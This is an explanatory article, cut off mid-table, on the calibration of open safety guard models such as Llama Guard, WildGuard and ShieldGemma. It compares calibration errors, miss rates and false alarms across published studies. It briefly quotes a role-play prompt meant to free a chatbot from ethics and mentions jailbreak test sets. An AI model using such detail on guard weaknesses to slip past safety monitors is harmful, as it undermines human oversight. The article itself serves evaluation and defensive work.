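# How well calibrated are open guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard?

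## What does it mean for a guard model to be calibrated?

A guard model is a language model that classifies a chatbot's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The company running the chatbot places the guard between the user and the model that writes the answers, so that the system can block a flagged message or replace a flagged answer with a refusal. Developers usually make a guard by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Several developers publish open guards, meaning that anyone can download the weights (the numbers that define the model) and run the guard themselves.

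Guard models like these base each verdict on a probability. A guard is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. An operator with a well-calibrated guard can apply the high-confidence verdicts automatically and send the rest to a person. If the guard is poorly calibrated, some of the high-confidence verdicts are doubtful too, and the operator can't identify them from the guard's output.

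### Prompts and responses

Guards perform two tasks. Prompt classification judges whether the user's message is harmful, and response classification judges whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, given the prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a single exchange, in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe and the guard classifies it as criminal planning.

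A prompt can also be harmful when the response to it is harmless. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a training example in which the user tells the chatbot to play a non-human entity, free of human ethics, and to describe in French the "inherent nature" of people from the Middle East, and the chatbot declines.

### Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, which is based on its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the first token of Llama Guard's output is either "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists codes for the violated categories. The harm policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The policy is part of the guard's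 input, so operators can rewrite it. To train the model to follow a changed policy, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the example's label to "safe". Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to probe models for failures, labeled 13,997 prompts and responses, three quarters of which were used for training. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, and an internal Llama model wrote the responses.

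The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and academic partners released WildGuard in June 2024. It also has 7 billion parameters and is based on a model from the French company Mistral. It answers three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Its instruction contains no policy, so the model learns what counts as harmful from its training data. Rao and colleagues built this set of about 87,000 items around 13 kinds of risk, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Most of the labels came from other models. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the synthetic exchanges, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier, labelled the prompts from real chat logs. When people annotated 500 of the GPT-4-labelled items, the majority agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompt harm,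 95% for refusal and only 82% for response harm.

Google released its guard a month later, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters based on its Gemma 2 models. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes how the guard checks one rule at a time. The input contains the text and a single policy, such as the one against hate speech, and the output starts with "Yes" if the text violates the policy and "No" if it does not. Google trained it on six harm types: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. The training text is mostly synthetic, much of it generated by Google's Gemini. The team narrowed a large pool down to 15,000 examples, favouring those on which an earlier Gemma model was least certain, and three human raters voted on the labels for each one.

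ShieldGemma checks a text against one policy at a time, which makes it harder to assess its confidence in an overall verdict. To test a text against all the policies, the ShieldGemma team ran the guard once for each policy and took the highest probability. Even if each probability were exactly right, the chance that the text violates at least one policy could be higher than that maximum, in which case the combined figure would be too low. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards, including WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard, on twelve labelled datasets. They left out ShieldGemma because it handles only one policy per query.

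All three families are still available, but only Meta's has changed much as a text classifier. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and classifies both text and images, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. It came out in April 2025 and was still the current release in mid-2026, according to a guide by Tech Jack Solutions. Its policy is now based on a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, instead of Meta's original list, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. ShieldGemma 2 moderates images, and Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation, last updated in January 2026, still lists the first version for text. WildGuard is still the 2024 model. When OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, checked its repository in June 2026, the last change was from December 2024. Other developers have since released open guards, including Qwen3Guard,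 which has graded risk levels and comes from Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), and a small guard presented in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. Each new version has new weights, so a calibration figure for Llama Guard 2 can't be assumed to hold for Llama Guard 4.

### Reading a probability from a guard

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. To read a probability from a guard, researchers take the scores at the point where the verdict appears, keep only those of the two verdict tokens, and apply the softmax to that pair. If *u* is the score of "unsafe" and *s* the score of "safe", then

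P(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

and P(safe) is the remainder. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a lead of 3.9 gives 0.98. Whatever probability the model had placed on other tokens drops out: a guard that put 0.6 on "unsafe", 0.2 on "safe" and 0.2 on everything else ends up with 0.75 for "unsafe". The guard's confidence is the larger of the two rescaled probabilities, the one that belongs to the verdict it chose.

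Liu and colleagues use this calculation for every guard they test, with "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful" in place of "unsafe" and "safe" where a guard's format requires it. The formula in *ShieldGemma* adds a temperature that can flatten or sharpen the probabilities and a constant that pulls them towards one half. At the settings the Google team used for its published results, it reduces to the softmax over two tokens. The same paper lists WildGuard among guards that give only a yes or no, which is true of the text it prints, but anyone with the weights can recover the underlying scores. WildGuard gives its verdict on the response last, after its answers about the request and the refusal. Because a language model's scores depend on everything it has already written, the probability of a harmful response is conditional on those two answers.

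### Calibration and its measures

Perfect calibration has an exact definition. For every value *p*, among the verdicts that have confidence *p*, the share that is correct equals *p*:

P(verdict correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Calibration is different from accuracy. A guard that gave every verdict with confidence 0.70 and was correct 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, despite getting 30% of its verdicts wrong. A guard that was correct 95% of the time at a constant confidence of 0.80 would be far more useful, though miscalibrated. It would be underconfident, because its confidence is lower than the share of its verdicts that are correct. A guard is overconfident if its confidence is higher than that share. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the label in a test set, so the same guard can be well calibrated on one dataset and badly calibrated on another.

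No test set contains enough verdicts at a confidence of exactly 0.914 to check the definition directly. Researchers therefore sort verdicts into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of verdicts in the test set, nₘ is the number in bin *m*, accₘ is the share of those that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. ECE uses the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence, so it does not by itself distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor calibration, but this is a rule of thumb. ECE also varies somewhat with the choice of bins.

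A reliability diagram shows the comparison that the ECE summarizes in one number. Confidence runs along the horizontal axis and accuracy up the vertical one, with a bar for each bin. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and one that rises above it indicates underconfidence. The bars do not show how many verdicts each bin holds, and a bin with four verdicts can show a large gap that barely affects the ECE. Liu and colleagues therefore print a histogram of the confidences above each diagram.

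The left half of a guard's reliability diagram is empty if the horizontal axis shows the probability of the chosen verdict. The guard chooses the more probable of two verdicts whose probabilities sum to 1, so the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5. Liu and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal bins. The first seven are always empty, and the eighth, which runs from 0.467 to 0.533, can contain only values of 0.5 or more. Some diagrams in the wider literature on classifiers put the probability of "unsafe" on the horizontal axis and the share of items that are harmful on the vertical. These use the whole range, because a confident "safe" verdict means a probability of "unsafe" near 0. A reader has to check the axis labels before comparing two diagrams.

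Four other measures come up often in work on guards.

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags) at a fixed threshold.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability of "unsafe" and the truth, with 1 standing for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one.
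- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the guard gave to the correct verdict, and it grows without limit as a wrong verdict nears full confidence.

Guard developers have mostly reported classification metrics. Rao and colleagues report F1 for WildGuard, and *ShieldGemma* reports AUPRC and F1 at the best threshold. Neither metric changes if every probability moves closer to 0 or 1, as long as the items keep their order and none crosses the threshold. The Brier score and NLL do change, but a guard can improve either score in two ways, by separating harmful from harmless text more sharply or by stating more accurate probabilities.

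### One hundred verdicts

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. Its confidence is 0.98 in 80 of them, of which 68 are right, and 0.70 in the other 20, of which 14 are right.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of verdicts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.104 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 10.4%, and all of it comes from the more confident verdicts. On a reliability diagram, the guard would have one bar at 0.70 that meets the diagonal and one at 0.98 that stops short of it, at 0.85.

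The Brier score for the same verdicts is 0.158 and the NLL is 0.605. If the guard had given the 80 verdicts a confidence of 0.85, equal to their accuracy, the ECE would be zero, the Brier score 0.144 and the NLL 0.460. NLL changes the most because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong verdict at 0.98 adds 3.91 to the NLL total before averaging, compared with 1.20 for a wrong verdict at 0.70. The Brier penalties are 0.96 and 0.49. In either case, the guard's accuracy is 82% and its decisions at a threshold of one half are the same.

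A moderator using this guard might save time by letting every verdict at 0.90 or above take effect automatically and reading the rest. If the guard's confidence of 0.98 were accurate, one or two of the 80 automatic verdicts would be wrong, but 12 are. Reading the other 20 turns up 6 more mistakes, so the moderator catches only a third of the guard's 18. Some of the 12 missed mistakes will be harmful messages that the guard let through and others harmless ones that it blocked, but the ECE doesn't show how many there are of each.

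The moderator also can't set a sensible threshold. Someone who thinks that passing a harmful message is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should block whenever the probability of harm is above 5%. A "safe" verdict at 0.98 puts that probability at 2%, so the message goes through. If the "safe" verdicts in this group are wrong as often as the group as a whole, the real probability is 15%, and the moderator is passing messages that they should block by their own standard.

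## How large are the measured calibration errors?

Three studies have each tested several released guards on several labelled datasets. They report average expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 7.6% to 28.5%, most of them between 10% and 25%. ECE can vary more across datasets than between guards. WildGuard, for instance, had an ECE of 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested nine guards. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with general-purpose language models on the same items. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve released guards, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. All three studies tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They also all used the BeaverTails and XSTest datasets, so a flaw in the labels of either would affect all three sets of results.

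### Nine guards on public datasets

Besides WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard, Liu and colleagues tested five guards from other developers. NVIDIA made two of them, Aegis-Guard-Defensive and Aegis-Guard-Permissive, by training Llama Guard further. The defensive version treats doubtful text as unsafe, while the permissive version treats it as safe. The other three, MD-Judge and two classifiers from HarmBench, judge only responses. HarmBench is a project for testing attacks on chatbots, and its classifiers were built to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Liu and colleagues therefore tested six guards on prompt classification and all nine on response classification.

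The team compared only the safe-or-unsafe verdict, because the guards sort harms into different categories. They excluded hosted moderation services, whose scores are not simply probabilities, as well as ShieldGemma with its one policy per query. Confidence came from the two verdict tokens, and the ECE from 15 bins. Eleven of their twelve datasets supplied the main results:

| Task | Dataset | Texts | Harmless | Harmful |
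|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | OpenAI Moderation | texts labelled for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content | 1,158 | 522 |
| Prompts | ToxicChat | users' messages to an online chatbot demo | 2,491 | 362 |
| Prompts | Aegis | prompts from a public Anthropic dataset | 126 | 233 |
| Prompts | SimpleSafetyTests | hand-written harmful requests | 0 | 100 |
| Prompts | XSTest | unsafe requests, and safe ones with similar wording | 250 | 200 |
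| Prompts | HarmBench | requests meant to draw out harmful answers | 0 | 239 |
| Prompts | WildGuardMix | synthetic, real and annotator-written prompts | 971 | 754 |
| Responses | BeaverTails | answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot | 894 | 1,106 |
| Responses | SafeRLHF | answers from three Alpaca models | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses | HarmBench | answers from various models | 326 | 270 |
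| Responses | WildGuardMix | answers from a range of models | 1,440 | 285 |

BeaverTails and SafeRLHF each contain more than 2,000 items, so Liu and colleagues used a random sample of 2,000 from each to save computing. The next table gives each guard's average ECE and its lowest and highest ECE on any single dataset.

| Guard | Prompts: average ECE (%) | Prompts: range | Responses: average ECE (%) | Responses: range |
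|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0–68.1 | 22.7 | 14.2–29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 12.2–34.7 | 23.2 | 12.8–29.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6–33.4 | 24.0 | 11.1–32.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 8.0–50.5 | 26.1 | 18.1–30.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 8.2–59.4 | 19.4 | 15.2–25.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4–33.8 | 18.8 | 12.8–23.3 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 7.7–17.7 |
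| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 | 13.1–25.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 | 15.1–52.5 |

WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, 11.4%. Of the 78 combinations of guard and dataset, 11 had an ECE below 10%.

The ECE of the first Llama Guard varied the most. It was 9.0% on OpenAI Moderation and 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts. An ECE that high requires a guard to be confident and wrong on a large share of the items. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so the mistakes were harmful requests that it classified as safe. HarmBench-Llama had an ECE of 15.1% on the HarmBench responses, which come from a variant of its developers' validation set, and 52.5% on the WildGuardMix responses.

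The averages give every dataset the same weight, so the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests count as much as the 2,853 in ToxicChat. Weighting the datasets by size would change the ranking. WildGuard's average calibration error for prompts would be 21.0%, the highest of the six guards, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive's would be the lowest at 14.0%. WildGuard did best on SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and HarmBench, which are small, and much worse on the three large sets. Neither weighting is correct, and an operator choosing a guard would learn more from the results on the dataset most like their own traffic than from either average.

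The errors for prompts were larger still on the twelfth dataset, which contains 602 HarmBench exchanges. Some of the prompts use jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a chatbot's safety training. The six guards' ECEs on all the prompts ranged from 34.9% (WildGuard) to 69.3% (the first Llama Guard). On the responses, the nine guards' ECEs ranged from 12.1% to 30.8%.

### Is 10% a meaningful line?

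Liu and colleagues cite no source for their 10% threshold, and it does not follow from the definition of ECE, so it is best to treat it as a convention.

A ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy matters more when confidence is high. If verdicts with a confidence of 0.98 are right 88% of the time, the guard makes six times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, 12% instead of 2%. At a confidence of 0.70, the same gap means 40% mistakes instead of 30%, and an operator who already planned to have a person review those verdicts loses little.

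Chance also adds to the ECE, especially in small datasets. A perfectly calibrated guard whose verdicts were spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1 would still have an ECE of about 5% on 200 items and about 1.6% on 2,000. The accuracy in each bin would differ somewhat from its expected value, and these differences can't cancel out because ECE adds up absolute gaps. The effect is smaller for a guard whose confidences are almost all close to 1. Chance therefore explains little of the error on the 2,000 BeaverTails items, where all nine guards were above 10% and Llama Guard 3 reached 32.3%, but it could explain a good part of an ECE of 8% on a dataset of 200.

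### Guards and general-purpose models

Instead of using a guard, an operator could ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful and read off its probability in the same way. Hu tested whether guards are better calibrated than ordinary models used this way, on about 200 items from each of seven datasets. Roughly half of the items were harmful.

Hu tested the guards on six of the seven datasets: BeaverTails, XSTest, Aegis, prompts from WildGuard's dataset, ToxiGen (statements about social groups) and ToxiChat. ToxiChat consists of dialogues derived from Reddit and is not the ToxicChat that Liu and colleagues used. Hu left out the seventh because it is about whether everyday actions are immoral, which the guards are not designed to judge. Each guard judged about 1,200 items in total.

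Hu read the guards' confidence from their verdict tokens, as Liu and colleagues did. Hu gave the general-purpose models a standard instruction to answer (A) to flag the text or (B) to let it through, then rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1. These six models, all with open weights and between 7 and 32 billion parameters, were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Ai2's OLMo-2-7B.

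| Model | ECE (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 7.6 | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 9.2 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15.5 | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.8 | 3.8 | 50.2 |
| General-purpose models (mean of six) | 20.5 | 32.9 | 18.2 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a model flagged, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it let through. All four guards had a lower ECE and a lower false-alarm rate than the general-purpose average. On average, the guards remained lower on both measures whichever of the six datasets Hu removed. Overlap with training data doesn't seem to explain the difference either. WildGuard and Aegis had trained on data that overlaps with the datasets of the same name, but the guards' ECE still averaged 13% on the pairings without a documented overlap, compared with 12.5% over all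 pairings.

Good calibration did not always come with good detection. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, including most of those in BeaverTails. Hu attributes this to ShieldGemma's policy, which covers only four types of harm.

Llama-3.1-8B considerably raises the general-purpose models' average ECE, which is 20.5%. It flagged 85% of harmless items across the seven datasets, and its ECE was about 35% on the six used for the guards. The other five general-purpose models averaged about 17%, slightly better than ShieldGemma. Qwen2.5-32B did best at about 14%, which was also better than Llama Guard 3.

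Three of the guards can also be compared with a general-purpose model from the same family. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2%, while Mistral-7B's was about 20%. Llama Guard 3's was 15.5%, compared with 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. But ShieldGemma 9B, at 17.8%, was no better than Gemma-2-9B, at about 17%. If these pairs are representative, training a model to moderate can improve its calibration substantially or not at all.

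Comparisons between the guards and the general-purpose models may not be entirely fair, since the guards answered in their own formats and the general-purpose models chose between two letters. Swapping the letters changed some results. Hu tried this with four of the general-purpose models on three datasets, and Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B went from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse, in four of their six tests.

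The comparison also depends on how one measures a general-purpose model's confidence. Hu had each of the six models state its confidence as a number from 1 to 10 along with its verdict, and in every case that number was better calibrated than the token probability. With all seven datasets pooled, the ECE of the stated numbers ranged from 4.0% to 18.9% and averaged about 11%, against about 20% for the token probabilities. The 11% average is slightly lower than the guards' 12.5%, but the two are not strictly comparable, because pooling lowers the ECE a little and the 11% includes the seventh dataset.

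A simple correction also narrows the gap. Hu divided the difference between each general-purpose model's two scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any verdict. With the constant fitted on half the items, the ECE on the other half fell to between 3.5% and 11.8%. The guards in the table were not corrected, so this does not show that a corrected general-purpose model is better calibrated than a corrected guard. The table shows only that, without correction and judged by token probabilities, these guards are on average better calibrated than these six models.

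Small differences between the guards mean little. Hu's 95% confidence intervals for the general-purpose models, each tested on about 1,400 items, extend about two to three percentage points on either side. If the guards' intervals are similar, the test can distinguish ShieldGemma from Aegis and WildGuard, but not those two from each other.

### Twelve guards, including newer releases

Neither of these studies covers Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues tested twelve guards: Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, NVIDIA's NemoGuard, three sizes each of Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma, and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian.

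They used seven datasets. The prompts came from ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, XSTest and PHTest. PHTest contains prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, and they kept only those that annotators had marked as harmless. The responses came from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF (1,000 prompt-response pairs) and XSTest-Response, a set of answers published by WildGuard's developers.

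The team ran each guard with its official input template and recommended settings. They used Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts borderline text as unsafe. The paper does not state the number of bins or how the team combined ShieldGemma's separate policy checks into one probability. The second omission makes the ShieldGemma figures harder to interpret.

| Guard | ECE (%) | Brier score | NLL |
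|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8 | 0.108 | 0.353 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 0.119 | 0.404 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 0.104 | 0.502 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 0.127 | 1.687 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.2 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1 | 0.166 | 0.508 |
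| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6 | 0.136 | 0.516 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8 | 0.183 | 0.642 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 0.207 | 0.626 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B (the team's own) | 8.8 | 0.085 | 0.326 |

The last row is LLaDA-Guard, the guard that Lek and colleagues were presenting. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, and it had the best average on all three measures. The team also chose the datasets and the competitors' settings, which is a reason for caution about LLaDA-Guard's lead. This matters less for comparisons among the other twelve guards, in which the team had no obvious stake.

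Among those twelve, newer guards were not better calibrated than older ones. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, had the lowest ECE and was the only one below 10%. Llama Guard 4 and the three sizes of Qwen3Guard, all released in 2025, had higher ECEs. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated either. The larger Qwen3Guard models had lower ECEs, but ShieldGemma's 27-billion-parameter version had a higher ECE than its 9-billion-parameter version.

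The ranking of the best-calibrated guards depends on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 2B had an ECE of 65.4% on PHTest, and several other guards were above 20%, while Llama Guard 3 was at 7.5%. Without PHTest, WildGuard would have the lowest average ECE of the twelve guards at 8.8%, and Llama Guard 3 would be fourth at 9.8%.

The choice of dataset could matter more than the choice of guard. Liu and colleagues consider a guard poorly calibrated if its ECE is above 10%. All twelve guards were below that threshold on XSTest-Response, where the highest ECE was 8.1%. On BeaverTails all twelve were above it, ranging from 10.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 42.4% for ShieldGemma 2B.

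A guard that gave every text a 50% probability of being unsafe would have a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.693. All twelve guards had better Brier scores than this baseline, though Granite Guardian 2B and ShieldGemma 2B were only slightly better. Eleven also had a better NLL. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which had an NLL of 1.687 even though its ECE and Brier score were unremarkable.

This combination arises when a guard gives some wrong verdicts with near certainty. If the guard assigned the correct verdict a probability of one in a million, that item adds 13.8 to the NLL total before averaging, but at most 1 to the Brier total. For an operator who acts only on whether confidence exceeds 0.90, a wrong verdict at 0.999999 is no worse than one at 0.95. The difference matters to anyone who multiplies the probabilities or combines them with other evidence, because one such error can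 outweigh everything else.

Of the twelve guards, Granite Guardian 5B had the best NLL, at 0.353, but ranked third on ECE, so none came first on all three measures.

### Other measurements, and what developers publish

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tests a way to make guards less sensitive to rewording, reports ECE for six released guards. Its figures come from one dataset, BeaverTails, unlike the averages above.

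| Guard | ECE on BeaverTails (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 4.7 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 72 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3 | 68 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3 | 48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3 | 48 |

ShieldGemma's errors here are among the largest reported for a released guard. Its accuracy is also below 50%, which is lower than a guard would get by flagging everything, because 55% of the items in Liu and colleagues' BeaverTails sample are harmful. Granite Guardian's results show that released guards are not always badly calibrated on this dataset. The 25.6% for Llama Guard 3 8B is close to the 26.6% that Lek and colleagues found on BeaverTails.

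*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports ECEs and Brier scores for Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and other guards, but these measure how well a guard can forecast the rest of a reply. The researchers stopped a chatbot's reply after its first 5 to 20 tokens, had the chatbot finish it 16 times, and used a judge model to estimate what share of the endings were unsafe. A guard scored well if its probability matched that share. The other studies compare a guard's verdict on a given text with a label, so the *ProbGuard* figures can't be added to the tables above.

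Every ECE in these tables except LLaDA-Guard's comes from researchers who did not build the guard. Liu and colleagues urged developers to measure calibration whenever they release a new guard. Lek and colleagues have since done so, as has at least one other team. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which presents ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images, reports an ECE of 4.3% for a version that outputs only a label. A correction like Hu's lowered it to 1.5%.

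In both papers, good calibration was one of the new guard's selling points, and developers whose guards are poorly calibrated have less reason to publish the result. A developer's low figure also applies only to the data the guard was tested on. The ECE of a single guard varies widely between datasets, so a guard with an ECE of 4.3% on one team's data could have a much larger error on another's.

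## Are the guards overconfident?

The guards are mostly overconfident. On one dataset, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 give most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence but are wrong about 28% and 18% of the time, respectively. WildGuard's confidence is similarly high there. However, some guards are underconfident on harmless prompts, and many of the expected calibration errors (ECEs) reported for the Llama Guards are larger than overconfidence alone could produce.

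### Confidence distributions and reliability diagrams

Liu and colleagues plot a histogram of confidences and a reliability diagram for four guards on the 1,725 WildGuardMix prompts. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most verdicts have a confidence between 90% and 100%. The three guards' ECEs on these prompts are 28.6%, 20.5% and 19.7%, respectively.

High confidence is justified when the verdicts are right. WildGuard's ECE was only 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 6.3% on the HarmBench prompts. On WildGuardMix, though, the calibration errors are too large for the confidence to be justified. A verdict with a confidence above 0.90 can be underconfident by at most 10 points, so a guard with most of its verdicts in that range is unlikely to reach an ECE of 20% through underconfidence.

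Liu and colleagues describe Aegis-Guard-Permissive, the fourth guard in the figure, differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they find its confidences less extreme but still concentrated above 90%, and take this as a further sign of overconfidence. In the appendix, which has diagrams for all nine guards on WildGuardMix and HarmBench, they conclude that the three Llama Guards, WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers tend to be overconfident, while the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge do not.

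The two Aegis-Guard models can't be exempt from overconfidence on every dataset. A guard's confidence in its chosen verdict is never below 50% and its accuracy is never above 100%, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 50%. On the HarmBench prompts, Aegis-Guard-Defensive had an ECE of 50.5% and Aegis-Guard-Permissive had one of 59.4%, so both must have been overconfident in at least some of their verdicts. The exemption is more plausible on the WildGuardMix prompts, where their ECEs were 8.0% and 12.6%. This argument doesn't show that MD-Judge was overconfident, because its highest ECE on the four main response datasets was 17.7%.

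### Misses and false alarms

A guard can be overconfident when it passes harmful text (a miss) or flags harmless text (a false alarm). Liu and colleagues list the rates of both errors for the three Llama Guards on the eleven main datasets, nine of which contain both harmful and harmless items. The miss rate is higher in 26 of the 27 combinations of guard and mixed dataset. The exception is Llama Guard 3 on the HarmBench responses, where it flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones and missed 3.7% of the harmful ones.

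Combining those rates with the number of items in each dataset gives these totals:

| Guard | Harmful items missed (%) | Harmless items flagged (%) | Share of all mistakes that are misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 47 | 6 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 35 | 7 | 74 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 8 | 72 |

Most errors are misses, even though the datasets contain more harmless items (8,656) than harmful ones (5,071). Misses alone don't prove overconfidence, because a guard could miss half of the harmful items with a confidence of 0.55 each time. The histograms make such low confidence unlikely for Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, at least on WildGuardMix.

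On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard's "safe" verdicts were wrong much more often than its "unsafe" verdicts. The published rates imply that it gave about 1,407 "safe" verdicts, of which 459 were wrong, and 318 "unsafe" verdicts, of which 23 were wrong. Its "safe" verdicts were therefore right 67% of the time and its "unsafe" verdicts 93%. If both kinds of verdict had an average confidence of 0.90, the "safe" verdicts would be overconfident by 23 points and the "unsafe" verdicts slightly underconfident. Llama Guard 3's "safe" verdicts were right 78% of the time and its "unsafe" verdicts 92%.

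An ECE based on confidence in the chosen verdict hides this difference because it puts "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts in the same bins. An operator who wants to act automatically on confident verdicts would do better to check the two kinds separately. With these guards, automatic blocking would be much more reliable than automatic approval.

Other guards differ in whether they more often miss harmful content or flag harmless content. In Hu's test, where about half of the items were harmful, misses made up about 88% of Llama Guard 3's mistakes and 93% of ShieldGemma 9B's, but a little under half of WildGuard's and Aegis's.

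Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, though only for the general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, which missed more than half of the harmful items, had an ECE of 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. A model's calibration error on one kind of text can therefore be much larger than its overall ECE.

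### A limit on overconfidence

Since confidence can't exceed 1, there is a limit to how much overconfidence can add to an ECE. In an overconfident bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most 1 − accuracy, which is the share of verdicts in the bin that are wrong. Adding up these bins, weighted by size, gives

Σ (nₘ / N) × (confₘ − accₘ) ≤ Σ (nₘ / N) × (1 − accₘ) ≤ error rate

where both sums cover only the overconfident bins. A guard that is wrong 18% of the time can have at most 18 points of overconfidence in its ECE. It reaches that figure only if it gives every wrong verdict in a bin where the average confidence is 1. Anything in the ECE beyond the error rate must be underconfidence.

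The limit is easiest to apply to a one-class test set. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain only harmful items, so the miss rate is the error rate. In both, the ECEs that Liu and colleagues report for the Llama Guards are higher than the miss rates:

| Guard | Dataset | Miss rate (%) | ECE (%) | Minimum underconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | SimpleSafetyTests | 13.0 | 32.6 | 19.6 |
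| Llama Guard | HarmBench prompts | 49.8 | 68.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | SimpleSafetyTests | 8.0 | 26.5 | 18.5 |
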